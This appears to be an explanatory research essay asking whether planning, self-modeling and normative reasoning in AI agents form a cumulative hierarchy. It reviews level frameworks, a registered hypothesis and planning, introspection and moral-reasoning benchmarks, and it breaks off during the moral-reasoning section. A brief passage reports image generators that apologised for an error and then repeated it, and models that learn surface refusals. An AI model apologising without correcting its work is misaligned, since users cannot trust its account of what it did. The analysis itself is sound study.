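# Do the capabilities behind AI agency form a cumulative hierarchy, and how can one test it?

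## Agency levels and what makes a hierarchy cumulative

In artificial intelligence (AI), agency is a system's capacity to pursue goals by acting on its surroundings. A program that books a flight and pays for it has more of this capacity than one that only lists the fares. Researchers, companies and regulators often describe such differences with level frameworks, whose numbered stages run from passive tools to systems that plan ahead, examine their own reasoning and weigh moral rules. Besides ranking systems, the numbering suggests that capabilities come in a fixed order, so that a system at one level also has the capabilities of every level below it. That may be true, but the people who propose these frameworks seldom test it against actual systems.

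### Agency and three capabilities

Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no widely accepted definition in AI. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses it for "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Its competitor Anthropic uses it for systems in which a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text) directs its own steps and tool use.

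Accounts also differ on how much agency requires. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) excludes a robot that follows a preset path, because nothing in the robot works out a course of action while it runs. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, include a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and periodically starts itself to check for dust. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, requires much more of an agent, which must make lasting changes to its environment, track that environment's state, and pursue its goals through multi-step planning. The planning condition is a problem for testing whether the capabilities form a hierarchy. If only things that plan count as agents, then "every agent that reasons about norms can also plan" is true by definition, and no experiment could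 disprove it. A test needs a weaker definition of agency that includes the vacuum cleaner and doesn't require planning.

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by working out in advance where they lead. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, simulates possible continuations of the game before it picks a move. According to Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, knowing that AlphaGo runs these simulations is enough to know that it has some planning ability.

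Self-modeling means representing one's own abilities, states or situation and using that representation. For example, a research agent that reaches a login page might recognize that it has no password and therefore ask the user for one. The request alone is weak evidence of self-modeling, because a fixed rule ("on a login page, ask the user") would produce the same request without a self-model.

Normative reasoning is working out what ought to be done under moral, social or legal norms, including when norms conflict. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot whether to break a patient's confidence to warn someone the patient has threatened. The chatbot is reasoning about norms if it identifies the duty of confidentiality and the duty to warn, and works out which should give way and why. A filter that blocks every message containing a patient's name complies with a norm without reasoning about it.

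### Four level frameworks

*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) grades a system from 0 (non-agentic) to 3 (a speculative "general intelligence" level) on each of eight dimensions: knowledge scope, perception, reasoning, interactivity, operation, contextualization, self-improvement and normative alignment. On the reasoning dimension, a system at 0 maps each input straight to an output. At 1 it breaks a task into subgoals, at 2 it also examines interim results and revises its strategy, and at 3 it models what other agents believe and want. On normative alignment, a system at 0 takes no account of norms. At 1 it follows explicit rules, at 2 it applies social or ethical norms in context, and at 3 it can reason about moral trade-offs in new situations. Wissuchek and Zschech drew most of the scheme from twelve overview papers. They then used Deep Research,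 an AI research tool from OpenAI, to apply the draft to 43 systems and suggest changes, and the normative dimension came from the tool's output.

Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz proposed a much simpler scheme in 2025, with six properties. A system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives its environment and can act on it. It is an agentic system if it also works in repeated cycles (iteration), changes its behavior in response to feedback (adaptation) and has a defined stopping point (termination). Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, built this scheme into a checklist for companies. Some products, such as assistants that only look up documents, cannot act on anything. For these, the checklist requires only a goal and perception for minimal agency, so the label no longer guarantees that a system can act.

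A forum post by an alignment researcher sorts algorithms into six levels. At level 1 a creature or program does what worked for its ancestors, at level 2 it learns from its own rewards and punishments, and at level 3 it copies others who did well in similar situations. At level 4 it plans by imagining the results of different actions and taking the one that comes out best. At level 5 it learns from experience how to think, for instance how long to deliberate, and at level 6 it improves its thinking by imitation or by imagining how another method would fare. The post describes level 3 as a special case of level 4, which is as explicit a claim of accumulation as any in these schemes. But a reader who tried to place real systems put DeepMind's AlphaZero at level 5, even though AlphaZero, as Chai and Railton recount, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and had no successful others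 to copy. The hierarchy could still be defended on the grounds that a level 4 algorithm *could* imitate if someone set it up to do so, but it would then rank kinds of algorithm rather than show what a particular system can do.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade how far a system's designers have arranged for it to run without its user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. As the levels rise, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who signs off risky steps, and finally an observer. The levels do not depend on what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues apply their levels to a single agent, keeping its model and tools the same throughout. They also describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in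 the background with nobody watching. This agent has high autonomy and hardly any capabilities, so a high level on this scale does not imply that an agent can plan, let alone carry out normative reasoning.

### Order within a dimension and order among dimensions

These frameworks make two kinds of claim that are easily confused: some order the levels within one dimension, and others order the dimensions themselves. An example of the first is that a system that can handle a plan with branches can also handle one without them. An example of the second is that no system reasons about norms unless it can plan. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes only the first, weaker kind of claim. It sets up separate ladders for how a system generates actions (from reactive to stateful to epistemic), how it models outcomes (from association to intervention to counterfactual) and how it adapts,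 but doesn't specify how far up one ladder a system must be before it can start on another.

The order of levels within a dimension can also build in an assumption. Wissuchek and Zschech place modeling other agents' minds above reflecting on one's own reasoning. But a system could conceivably guess what a negotiating partner wants without being able to check its own work. Their scoring form has no place to record such a system, because a rater must choose exactly one level per dimension. They initially made self-evaluation a separate dimension, then merged it into reasoning, one level above breaking a task into subgoals. The form therefore places planning before something like self-modeling by design, so ratings made with it can't test that order.

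Wissuchek and Zschech's scheme sets no order among its dimensions, and their own scores include an apparent counterexample to such an order. Copilot Agents, a Microsoft product that automates office tasks, scored 0 for reasoning and 2 for normative alignment, so it seems to be sensitive to norms without being able to plan. But it earned the 2 for respecting an organization's data-retention settings, sensitivity labels and security rules, which sounds more like the rule-following that the scheme places at level 1. Wissuchek and Zschech also used informed estimates for scores where developers had published too little. The case shows that the scheme permits this pattern, but it is weak evidence that a system without planning can reason about norms.

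### Agency profiles

Several authors describe each system by an agency profile instead of a single level. A profile scores the system separately on several dimensions, with no claim that the dimensions come in order. Chai and Railton hold that levels of agency beyond the most basic form are hard to place on one scale. They propose seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Their account still includes some dependence, since they define expectation as a combination of representation and goal-directedness, and they list self-reflection and self-regulation by norms among the additional features of "more sophisticated agency".

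Dung is more careful about which capabilities depend on which. His five dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons that the system can reflect on and endorse or reject). He holds that a system without at least minimal goal-directedness scores zero on the other four. A robot that picks its movements at random moves by itself and bumps into things, but it isn't an agent because it pursues nothing. He considers the other four dimensions conceptually independent, so a system could in principle score high on any of them and low on the rest. Other philosophers argue that one kind of agency does require another. But Dung's claim is about what is conceivable. Even if he is right, real AI systems might still fall into a strict order, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though height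 and weight are conceptually independent.

Dung also gives a sensible reading of the unqualified claim that system A has more agency than system B. The claim is true if A scores at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each scores higher on some dimension, they have different profiles and neither has more agency overall.

One can apply this rule to the scores in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which rates systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is acting without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so a physical setting counts for more than a simulated one. Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal to many subgoals that need balancing and sequencing, and its top level by definition includes all the levels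 before it. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung's rule ranks three of the six pairs that the four systems form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model from 2024, ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The rule doesn't order the other three pairs. The car ranks above Claude on autonomy and efficacy but below it on generality. It ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on three dimensions but again below on generality. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but ranks below it on every other dimension. Giving each system a single score for how agentic it is would require weighing generality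 against autonomy, and nobody has a principled way to do that.

These are expert judgments about four systems that are now old, and none of the four dimensions is self-modeling or normative reasoning. They show that crossing profiles are easy to find when one scores dimensions separately, but not that planning, self-modeling and normative reasoning cross in the same way.

### What "cumulative" means

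A cumulative hierarchy is an order of capabilities in which any system that has a higher one also has all the lower ones. Suppose the proposed order, from lowest to highest, is planning, self-modeling, and normative reasoning, and each system either passes or fails a test of each. Of the eight possible patterns of results, the hierarchy allows four: passing no tests, passing only planning, passing planning and self-modeling, and passing all three.

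| Planning | Self-modeling | Normative reasoning | Allowed? | What breaks the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail | fail | fail | yes | |
| pass | fail | fail | yes | |
| pass | pass | fail | yes | |
| pass | pass | pass | yes | |
| fail | pass | fail | no | self-modeling without planning |
| fail | fail | pass | no | normative reasoning without either of the others |
| pass | fail | pass | no | normative reasoning without self-modeling |
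| fail | pass | pass | no | both higher capabilities without planning |

Each forbidden pattern contains at least one Guttman error, a case in which a system passes a harder test and fails an easier one. The error is named after Louis Guttman, who developed this way of scaling test results in the 1940s. The more capabilities a cumulative hierarchy includes, the larger the share of patterns it rules out. With *k* capabilities there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible patterns, and the hierarchy allows only *k* + 1 of them. For ten capabilities, that is 11 out of 1,024. For three, it is 4 out of 8, so a fair number of systems would fit by chance.

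Some of the allowed patterns also provide no evidence about the order of the capabilities. Three capabilities can be ordered in six ways, and a system that passes every test or fails every test fits all six. Only a system with mixed results can favor one order over another. If twenty strong models all pass all three tests, a researcher still has no evidence about the order.

Another difficulty is that graded scores can fit or contradict a cumulative hierarchy depending on the pass mark, the score at which a system counts as having a capability. The scores from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel show this. With a pass mark of 3 on all four dimensions, AlphaGo passes only on autonomy, while ChatGPT-3.5 passes on goal complexity and generality but fails on autonomy. No order of the dimensions fits both results, because AlphaGo's puts autonomy at the bottom and ChatGPT-3.5's puts it above two others. With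 a pass mark of 2, AlphaGo passes on autonomy and goal complexity and the other three systems pass on everything, which fits a cumulative order. The results also fit one with a pass mark of 4. No pass mark is the natural choice, since nothing makes a 3 for autonomy equivalent to a 3 for generality.

### What a level number tells a regulator

If planning, self-modeling and normative reasoning form a cumulative hierarchy, a single number is enough to identify which of the three a system has. A level 2 system plans and models itself but does not reason about norms. If the hierarchy is not cumulative, a system with two of the capabilities could have any of three pairs, and a regulator who assumes the usual pair may be wrong about what the system can do.

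The checklist from Liu and colleagues uses more than one scale to rate a system's risk. It adopts the five autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues, under which a tool that only advises a human decision-maker sits at level 1 or 2, which by itself maps to low risk. But it also scores twelve dimensions of risk from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts a system in the highest tier. The illustrative decision-support tool averages only 1.42 but still lands in that tier, because some tools of its type handle regulated clinical or financial data. The same tool usually counts as a full agentic system on the six-property scheme, despite its low autonomy level. Autonomy and data sensitivity are not capabilities in a proposed hierarchy, and the scores are for typical products, not measured ones. Still, Liu and colleagues don't treat a low level on one scale as evidence about the others, which is the right policy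 until someone has shown that the scales are ordered.

The dimensions also call for different safeguards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie autonomy to monitoring and override, efficacy to safety controls, and goal complexity to the difficulty of checking whether a system pursues what its designers intended. They add that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. A level therefore describes a system as deployed, and it can change when the deployment changes.

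A cumulative order would let an evaluator skip some tests. A system that passes on normative reasoning would need no planning test, and a system that fails on planning would need no test for self-modeling. If the order is false, the second shortcut is more dangerous, because an unexpected capability would go unexamined. Even a true order would not rule out a worrying system that plans well and models itself well but cannot reason about norms at all, since this is one of the four patterns the hierarchy allows.

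## Deciding which kind of order is claimed

An evaluator who skips a test because of a supposed order assumes that the next system will fit that order too. How safe this assumption is depends on why earlier systems fit the order. The claim that normative reasoning "comes after" planning could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Four claims about order

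| Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it | What else follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: the higher capability includes the lower one | No system has the higher capability without the lower | No observation; one can only reject the definition | Dependence, and weak forms of the difficulty and acquisition claims |
| Difficulty: fewer systems pass the higher test | In a stated population, the higher test has the lower pass rate | An equal or higher pass rate on the higher test | None of the other claims |
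| Dependence: the higher capability cannot work without the lower | No system has the higher capability without the lower, and disabling the lower disables the higher | A well-measured system that has only the higher capability | Weak forms of the difficulty and acquisition claims |
| Acquisition: the higher capability arrives later | Systems that develop both develop the lower one first | Systems that develop the higher one first | None of the other claims |

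Under the weak forms, the higher capability can't be more common than the lower one or arrive before it, but the two may be equally common or arrive together. The weak forms also concern capabilities, not test results. If the planning test is very hard and the norms test is easy, more systems may pass the norms test than the planning test, even if normative reasoning depends on planning.

The difficulty claim is the easiest to establish and the least informative. Suppose seven of ten systems pass a planning test and three pass a test of normative reasoning. The difficulty claim is true of this sample, but the three systems that pass the normative reasoning test may be the same three that fail the planning test. In that case, no system has both capabilities and the hierarchy is false.

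A cumulative hierarchy can also hold when no capability depends on another. Every new car with heated seats has seat belts, though the heating would work just as well without them. Similarly, if AI developers always trained their models to plan before training them to discuss ethics, the models might fit a cumulative order, but that order would break as soon as one developer trained a model to discuss ethics first.

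The order in which capabilities appear isn't a reliable guide to dependence either. Children get teeth before they learn to read, but nobody needs teeth to read. One capability may also be necessary for learning another but not for using it. Children ordinarily learn to speak by hearing other people, yet adults who go deaf can still speak. So "planning is a prerequisite" could mean that a system needs planning to learn normative reasoning or that it needs planning to use it. Only the claim about use, which is the dependence claim in the table, implies that a finished system with the higher capability still has the lower one.

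Chai and Railton list planning and self-monitoring as a single capacity, which comes close to a definitional claim. A profile with one score for both can't show whether a system could have either without the other.

### Tomasello's sequence of agents

Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist at Duke University, makes the most detailed argument for a real order. Penguin Random House's description of his book *The Evolution of Agency* gives the sequence as goal-directed, intentional, rational and socially normative agency. *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (Tomasello, 2024) explains what each type adds. A goal-directed agent, such as a lizard, decides only whether to perform a particular action. An intentional agent, such as a squirrel, imagines alternative actions and their likely results, then picks one and suppresses the rest. A rational or "metacognitive"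 agent, such as a chimpanzee, can also reconsider a decision when it gets new information. Humans added shared agency, in which they pursue goals together and hold one another to norms.

In this sequence, planning first appears in intentional agents, something close to self-modeling in rational agents, and norms in humans. Level frameworks suggest nearly the same order for AI.

In Tomasello's model, an executive tier monitors and controls action and attention, and a metacognitive tier monitors and controls the executive tier's thinking and planning. The argument for dependence is that the metacognitive tier would have nothing to supervise without an executive tier. This is a good argument, but much of its force comes from how Tomasello defines metacognition. A system that monitored only its own movements would not count as metacognitive, however well it did so. The empirical claim is that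 self-monitoring in real animals and children takes this tiered form.

Tomasello's timeline for children also differs from his timeline for evolution. In evolution, joint agency (working with a partner toward a shared goal) comes after metacognitive agency, which great apes already have. In children, joint agency emerges at 9 to 12 months and metacognitive agency only at 3 to 4 years. So joint agency can't depend on metacognitive agency, unless what toddlers do is too limited to count as joint agency. Tomasello does say that they manage it only with an adult's support. He also places the start of collective agency, which involves a group's conventions and norms, at 3 to 4 years. Since collective and metacognitive agency emerge at the same age, the ages don't show whether either depends on the other.

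Some self-monitoring may depend on social capabilities, rather than the reverse. Tomasello describes an experiment in which O'Madagain and colleagues let apes and children choose where the best food was, then gave them a reason to doubt their choice. After seeing new physical evidence, 5-year-olds and many apes looked again, but 3-year-olds didn't. The 3-year-olds did look again when a peer chose differently, while the apes didn't. Tomasello considers this consistent with his view that children first learn to compare perspectives with other people and later do it alone. If he is right, part of human self-monitoring develops from social interaction, and a framework that puts all social capabilities at the top has part of the order reversed.

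The ages may also reflect a biological timetable. In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, Tomasello attributes what children learn at each age partly to architectures that evolved in human ancestors and develop in each child. AI systems do not inherit these architectures. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that people who want human-like AI could benefit from studying the evolutionary sequence. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) uses his work on children as a source of "signposts" for training social skills in AI. Both papers suggest ways to build AI, and neither implies that every AI system must go through the same steps.

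Some biologists doubt that the steps are distinct even in animals. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* accepts that agency has levels but argues that strict boundaries between them are hard to draw, citing sophisticated behavior in fish and invertebrates. If the boundaries are blurry, whether a species fits the sequence depends partly on where one draws them.

### Does self-modeling need planning?

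The philosopher Michael Bratman reaches a similar order through a thought experiment. In his essay "Valuing and the Will", he uses Paul Grice's method of designing a series of imaginary creatures. The simplest creatures act on their beliefs and desires. Later ones also make plans, and still later ones have policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons for action.

Plans help creatures with limited time and attention. Bratman (2017) explains in *Rational Planning Agency* that a partial plan settles a question about the future, raises the problem of how to carry it out, and filters the possible solutions. Someone who has decided to spend Monday in Chicago has to find a way to get there and can stop thinking about Monday lunches in Boston.

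A policy about one's own desires is a kind of plan. For example, a person who has resolved never to treat anger as a reason to send an email has planned for a class of future occasions. So in Bratman's construction, this kind of self-governance depends on planning. But the construction shows only that one can build a self-governing agent by starting from a planner, not that this is the only way to get one.

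Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" distinguishes desires from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that want. This requires something like a self-model, because the addict has to represent what he wants. Frankfurt calls an agent a "wanton" if it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. A wanton can still reason about how to get what it wants, so planning doesn't require this kind of self-reflection. But Frankfurt holds that only a being capable of reason can become critically aware of its own will.

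*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* makes the compatible point that an animal can choose actions by representing its goals and how its surroundings change, without representing its own mental states. Many mammals seem to lack such higher-order representations.

All this is good evidence that a system can plan without a self-model, but much weaker evidence that self-modeling requires planning. Suppose a program reads chest X-rays, estimates how likely its own answer is to be right, and passes uncertain cases to a radiologist. It represents its own reliability and uses that representation, which is all the definition of self-modeling requires, but it never works out where a sequence of actions would lead. Anyone who holds that planning must come before self-modeling has to say that this isn't really self-modeling.

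### Does normative reasoning need a self-model?

Someone who asks "should I act on this desire?" has to represent the desire as their own, so in this case Frankfurt's second-order desires seem to support the claim that normative reasoning depends on self-modeling. But a lot of normative reasoning is about other people. A chatbot that advises a doctor about confidentiality needs to represent the doctor's duties, and it isn't obvious why it would need to represent itself. Frankfurt says that second-order desires need not express a moral view, which allows self-modeling without normative reasoning but doesn't rule out normative reasoning without self-modeling.

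The case for dependence is stronger for systems that keep their own conduct within norms. Chai and Railton cite a principle from control theory that an effective regulator needs a model of the process it regulates and of its own capacity to affect that process. A system that regulates its own conduct would then need a model of itself. They also describe children's moral development as closely tied to more general abilities, such as estimating the outcomes of actions and planning alone or with others. That may mean only that these abilities help each other develop, not that any of them has to come first.

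They also point out that society already regulates corporations by norms without assuming that a corporation has a unified psyche. But a company's accounts and organization chart are a self-model of a sort, so corporations are not a counterexample to the need for a self-model.

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a system is committed to a norm or merely conforms to it. An experimenter changes the system's internal limits, for instance by cutting its memory or putting misleading text in its prompt. The system counts as committed, within some range of such changes, if it adjusts its strategy and continues to do as well as its limits allow. This tests behavior rather than self-modeling, so a system could pass without representing its limits.

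Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity to adjust is necessary and sufficient for commitment, and for acting on plans in Bratman's sense. If both claims are right, a system is committed to a goal exactly when it can act on plans for that goal, and neither capability comes before the other.

The word "norm" can cause confusion. For Bratman, planning already involves norms, because a person's plans should be consistent, include the necessary means, and stay reasonably stable over time. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* uses "normativity" to mean a system's ability to generate its own goals. Counting either as normative reasoning would make the proposed order a different claim from the one about moral, social and legal norms.

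### Two test cases

A chess engine plans by searching through possible continuations, as AlphaGo does in Go. It represents the board but not its own strengths and weaknesses, so it plans without much of a self-model. This refutes any framework that makes self-modeling a prerequisite for planning. But it is consistent with an order in which planning comes first, then self-modeling, then normative reasoning, because that order allows for systems that only plan.

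One could object that a tournament engine tracks the time left on its clock to decide how long to search, which is, strictly speaking, a representation of its own situation. But if that counts as self-modeling, so does almost any program with a timer.

A language model that reasons well about norms but can't plan would be a real counterexample. For example, a chat model might handle unfamiliar conflicts between duties as well as a good ethics student does, but be unable to work out a sequence of twenty actions in which each depends on the one before. The test must give the model a fair chance to show that it can plan. If the model can only answer one message at a time, its failure to carry out a long task may reflect a missing scaffold. If it writes a good twenty-step plan but loses track while executing it, it can still plan.

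Researchers are more likely to find such a case among older or smaller models than among the latest agents. Chai and Railton note that most modern agents already have components for planning, memory and tool use.

### When is a capability too thin to count?

A defender of the hierarchy can reply that such systems have only a limited version of the higher capability. The X-ray program attaches a number to its answers, and the chat model has learned what people tend to say about ethics.

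This reply can be right. Fleig-Goldstein describes image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologized, and then drew another picture with an elephant in it. More recent models do better, but the example shows that a model can use the language of accountability without being able to fix its mistake. Fleig-Goldstein also cites the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training produces only "shallow alignment", in which models learn to refuse certain requests but not to reason through new conflicts between norms such as honesty and harmlessness. Researchers can test this claim by giving models conflicts they haven't seen before.

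Tomasello makes the same kind of reply about infants. Six-month-olds who have watched one stuffed animal behave more nicely than another tend to reach for the nicer one. They seem to be choosing between alternatives earlier than his theory allows. He suggests they may just like the nicer animal and reach for it without comparing the two.

He supports this with tasks in which infants have to resist a tempting wrong option. In one, a baby finds a toy under one cloth and then watches someone hide it under another. Babies often go back to the old cloth, and don't reliably search under the new one until around 11 months. Such tasks make his reply testable, because younger infants could have succeeded and proved him wrong.

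He also reinterprets a study in which 20-month-olds asked for help when they were unsure. On his account, the children were monitoring a feeling of uncertainty about an action, not their own thinking. He again offers a separate standard for the full capability, namely reconsidering a decision after making it.

The reply makes the hierarchy untestable if the supposedly missing ingredient is the lower capability itself. Suppose a defender says that the chat model's ethics is thin because real normative reasoning involves working out where each option leads over many steps. The defender has then defined normative reasoning to include planning, so the claim that one depends on the other is true by definition.

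The reply also makes the hierarchy impossible to refute if its defenders choose the standard after seeing which systems break the order, or apply it only to those systems. If a strong planner's answers about ethics are no better than the chat model's, the planner's normative reasoning should fail the standard too.

Fleig-Goldstein faces a similar problem, since any performance, however bad, is the best possible under enough constraints. The solution is to require evidence of a material fact about the system that causes the error, so that "it was constrained" isn't just another name for the error. Likewise, someone who calls a capability thin should have to identify something else the system can't do that a system with the full capability could.

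### A hypothesis to register

Researchers can rule out such after-the-fact rescues by registering a hypothesis, which means depositing a dated copy before they collect data. The hypothesis below makes the dependence claim, because that claim could be false and, if true, would give evaluators a good reason to expect the same order in new systems. Researchers would add their tests, systems and pass marks before registering it. Methods for finding prerequisites would supply the details of the interventions.

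> The hypothesis is that, in AI systems with a fixed model and scaffold, self-modeling cannot work without planning, and normative reasoning cannot work without self-modeling. The self-modeling tests do not require multi-step plans. The normative tests use unfamiliar conflicts between moral, social or legal norms, and require neither multi-step plans nor a self-description. If the hypothesis is true, systems that pass the self-modeling tests will also pass the planning tests, and systems that pass the normative tests will also pass the other two sets, apart from the exceptions expected from measurement error. Disabling planning will disable self-modeling and normative reasoning, and disabling self-modeling will disable normative reasoning. The hypothesis is false if a higher capability survives the loss of a lower one, or if any system with the tools and time to pass a lower test fails it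 but passes a higher one, on enough fresh versions of both to make measurement error an unlikely explanation. Lower pass rates on the higher tests, or later acquisition of the higher capabilities during training, will not by themselves count as evidence of dependence. Nobody may dismiss a pass as "thin" except by criteria written here in advance and applied to every system.

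## Choosing tests of planning, self-modeling and normative reasoning

The registered hypothesis includes three capabilities but no tests for them. AI researchers usually measure a capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures, so it helps to look at what a model has to do and how it earns points.

### Planning

Planning is the easiest of the three to test, because a computer can check a plan by simulating it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 newly generated tasks, such as stacking blocks and moving packages between cities. Each model received a formal description of the possible actions, the starting state and the goal, and had to write out a complete plan without using any tools. A program then checked whether the plan reached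 the goal, regardless of its length. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, so that a name like "truck" no longer carried any meaning. This lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's total to 231 and GPT-5's to 152. Gemini's reasoning showed that it still recognized four of the eight kinds of task from their structure, but it solved only seven fewer tasks across the four kinds it never recognized. The scrambled version is better for testing a hierarchy, because knowing what words imply probably also helps a model with moral dilemmas, and a planning test should measure as little of that knowledge as possible.

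Even among these tasks, the order of difficulty depends on the system. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, but only 14 of 45 about rovers exploring a planet. LAMA, a widely used planning program, solved 15 of the spanner tasks and 34 of the rover tasks.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning when the model has to find the facts itself. The model builds a minute-by-minute travel itinerary or fills a shopping cart, using software tools to look up prices, opening hours and coupons. Code then checks the result. A travel plan gets partial credit for feasibility and for meeting the user's requests, but it counts as correct only if everything is right. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, updated in March 2026, with 58.9% of cases fully correct across travel and shopping, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 48.2%.

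The choice between partial and full credit can change which model ranks higher. On travel planning, GPT-5.2 has the higher partial-credit score, 85.8 against 83.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 35.0% of its itineraries are fully correct, against 61.5% of Claude's. An agent can also fail because it never looked up whether a museum was open, which doesn't necessarily mean it plans badly. Corrêa and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying all the facts at the start.

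ACPBench-Hard breaks planning into eight kinds of small problem, such as listing the actions that are possible now or working out whether a state can ever be reached, with 130 examples of each. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven open models on it and found that two abilities explained the results better than one. The first is working out what individual actions do, and the second is working out what is reachable. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first much more than the second. The evidence is limited, because the largest models had only 27 billion parameters and the improvement in fit was modest, with 86.1% of held-out results predicted correctly instead of 84.7%. But if planning is two abilities, a framework that treats it as a single step has to specify which one it means.

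Some planning tests are now too easy. PlanBench, an older test, has block-stacking tasks with at most five blocks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench tasks without special help.

Other tests measure much more than planning. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on phone tasks, and GPT-6 Astra ranks first with 76.9%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 75.7%. But half of the overall score is for tool use, and the rest is for memory, skills and work with sub-agents. So although the benchmark is a reasonable test of agents that plan, its overall score is a poor measure of planning ability.

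### Self-modeling

Researchers test self-modeling mainly by having models predict their own performance or report their own internal states. Barkan, Black and Sourbut took the first approach in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), asking models how likely they were to solve a coding task before they tried it. All the models were overconfident, but most gave higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not, although Claude models did show such a trend.

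A test of how well a model predicts its own success needs two scores. The first compares its average prediction with its actual success rate. A model that solves 60% of its tasks and predicts a 60% chance of success every time would do well on this score, even though its predictions don't distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. The second score, which is more useful here, is how often the model gives a higher probability to a task it solves than to one it fails. Random guessing would score 50%.

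Even a good score may not show self-modeling, because a model could be judging how hard a task would be for anyone. One can check whether a model predicts itself better than another model predicts it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behavior. The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests that it used information about itself that the records didn't contain. It had this advantage only on simple tasks.

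It is hard to know whether a model's report of its internal state is true. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this by creating the state himself. He added the pattern of activity that represents a concept to a model's internal processing, then asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, but it was right only about 20% of the time, even when Lindsey added the pattern at the most effective place and strength. The models he tested are no longer the leading ones, so this result shouldn't set expectations for current systems.

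A model's internal activity may also contain information that is missing from its answers. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from models' internal activity whether a proposed answer to a planning problem was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' stated judgments. But a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so this result doesn't mean the models had a self-model that they failed to express.

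Researchers can test whether a model uses its predictions about itself by giving it a decision that depends on them. Suppose a model gains a point for each correct answer, loses a point for each wrong one, and gets nothing if it declines. It should answer only when its chance of being right is above one half, so a model with a good self-model will decline the questions it would have got wrong. Short factual questions are best for this, because testing the hypothesis requires self-modeling tests that don't involve long plans.

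### Normative reasoning

Normative reasoning is harder to score because people can reasonably defend different answers to a dilemma. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee et al., 2025) scores the reasoning instead of the verdict. In 59% of its 1,000 dilemmas, the model advises a person, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, the model decides for itself, for instance whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

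Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria in all, with at least 20 for each dilemma. A second expert reviewed each list. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A perfect response meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones. The criteria cover whether the response identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them logically, reasons clearly, gives helpful guidance and avoids harmful advice.

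Chiu and colleagues ran 14 models on half of the dilemmas and mainly scored their thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Another AI model judged whether each trace met each criterion. On average, the traces met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about logical weighing.

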